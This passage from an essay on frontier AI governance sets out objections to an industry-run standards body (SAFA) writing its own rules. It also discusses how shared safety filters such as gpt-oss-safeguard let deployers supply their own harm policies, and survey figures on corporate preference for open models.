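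The strongest objections concern who writes those rules. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that developers who might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. ARI wants mandatory standards under government authority and notes that developers have weakened earlier safety promises. Others worry that SAFA could set rules that suit its founders and keep out competitors, especially developers of open models.

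SAFA's supporters can reply that frontier developers know the most about their models and that the government hadn't produced a system. ARI accepts the first point and wants developers to advise the people who set the rules. The reported plan leaves Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of evaluations, which would spare them the immediate burden. But SAFA would decide which models count as "frontier", so it could later evaluate these developers' models under rules they hadn't helped to write.

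Another objection is that a shared filter imposes one organisation's definition of harm on everyone. ROOST's answer is "bring your own policy", a design that lets each deployer give gpt-oss-safeguard its own rules. This is a good answer for deployers who can write a clear policy, but OpenAI observes that even experienced teams often struggle to do so. Many deployers will probably copy OpenAI's published teen policies with few changes, which would spread one company's definitions, though each deployer could still edit them.

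The documents don't show how many deployers make each choice. François and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the investment firm a16z in which 46% of leaders at Fortune 500 companies strongly preferred open-source models. That figure is about models, and a company that prefers an open model may still rent its filter from Amazon or build one in-house.
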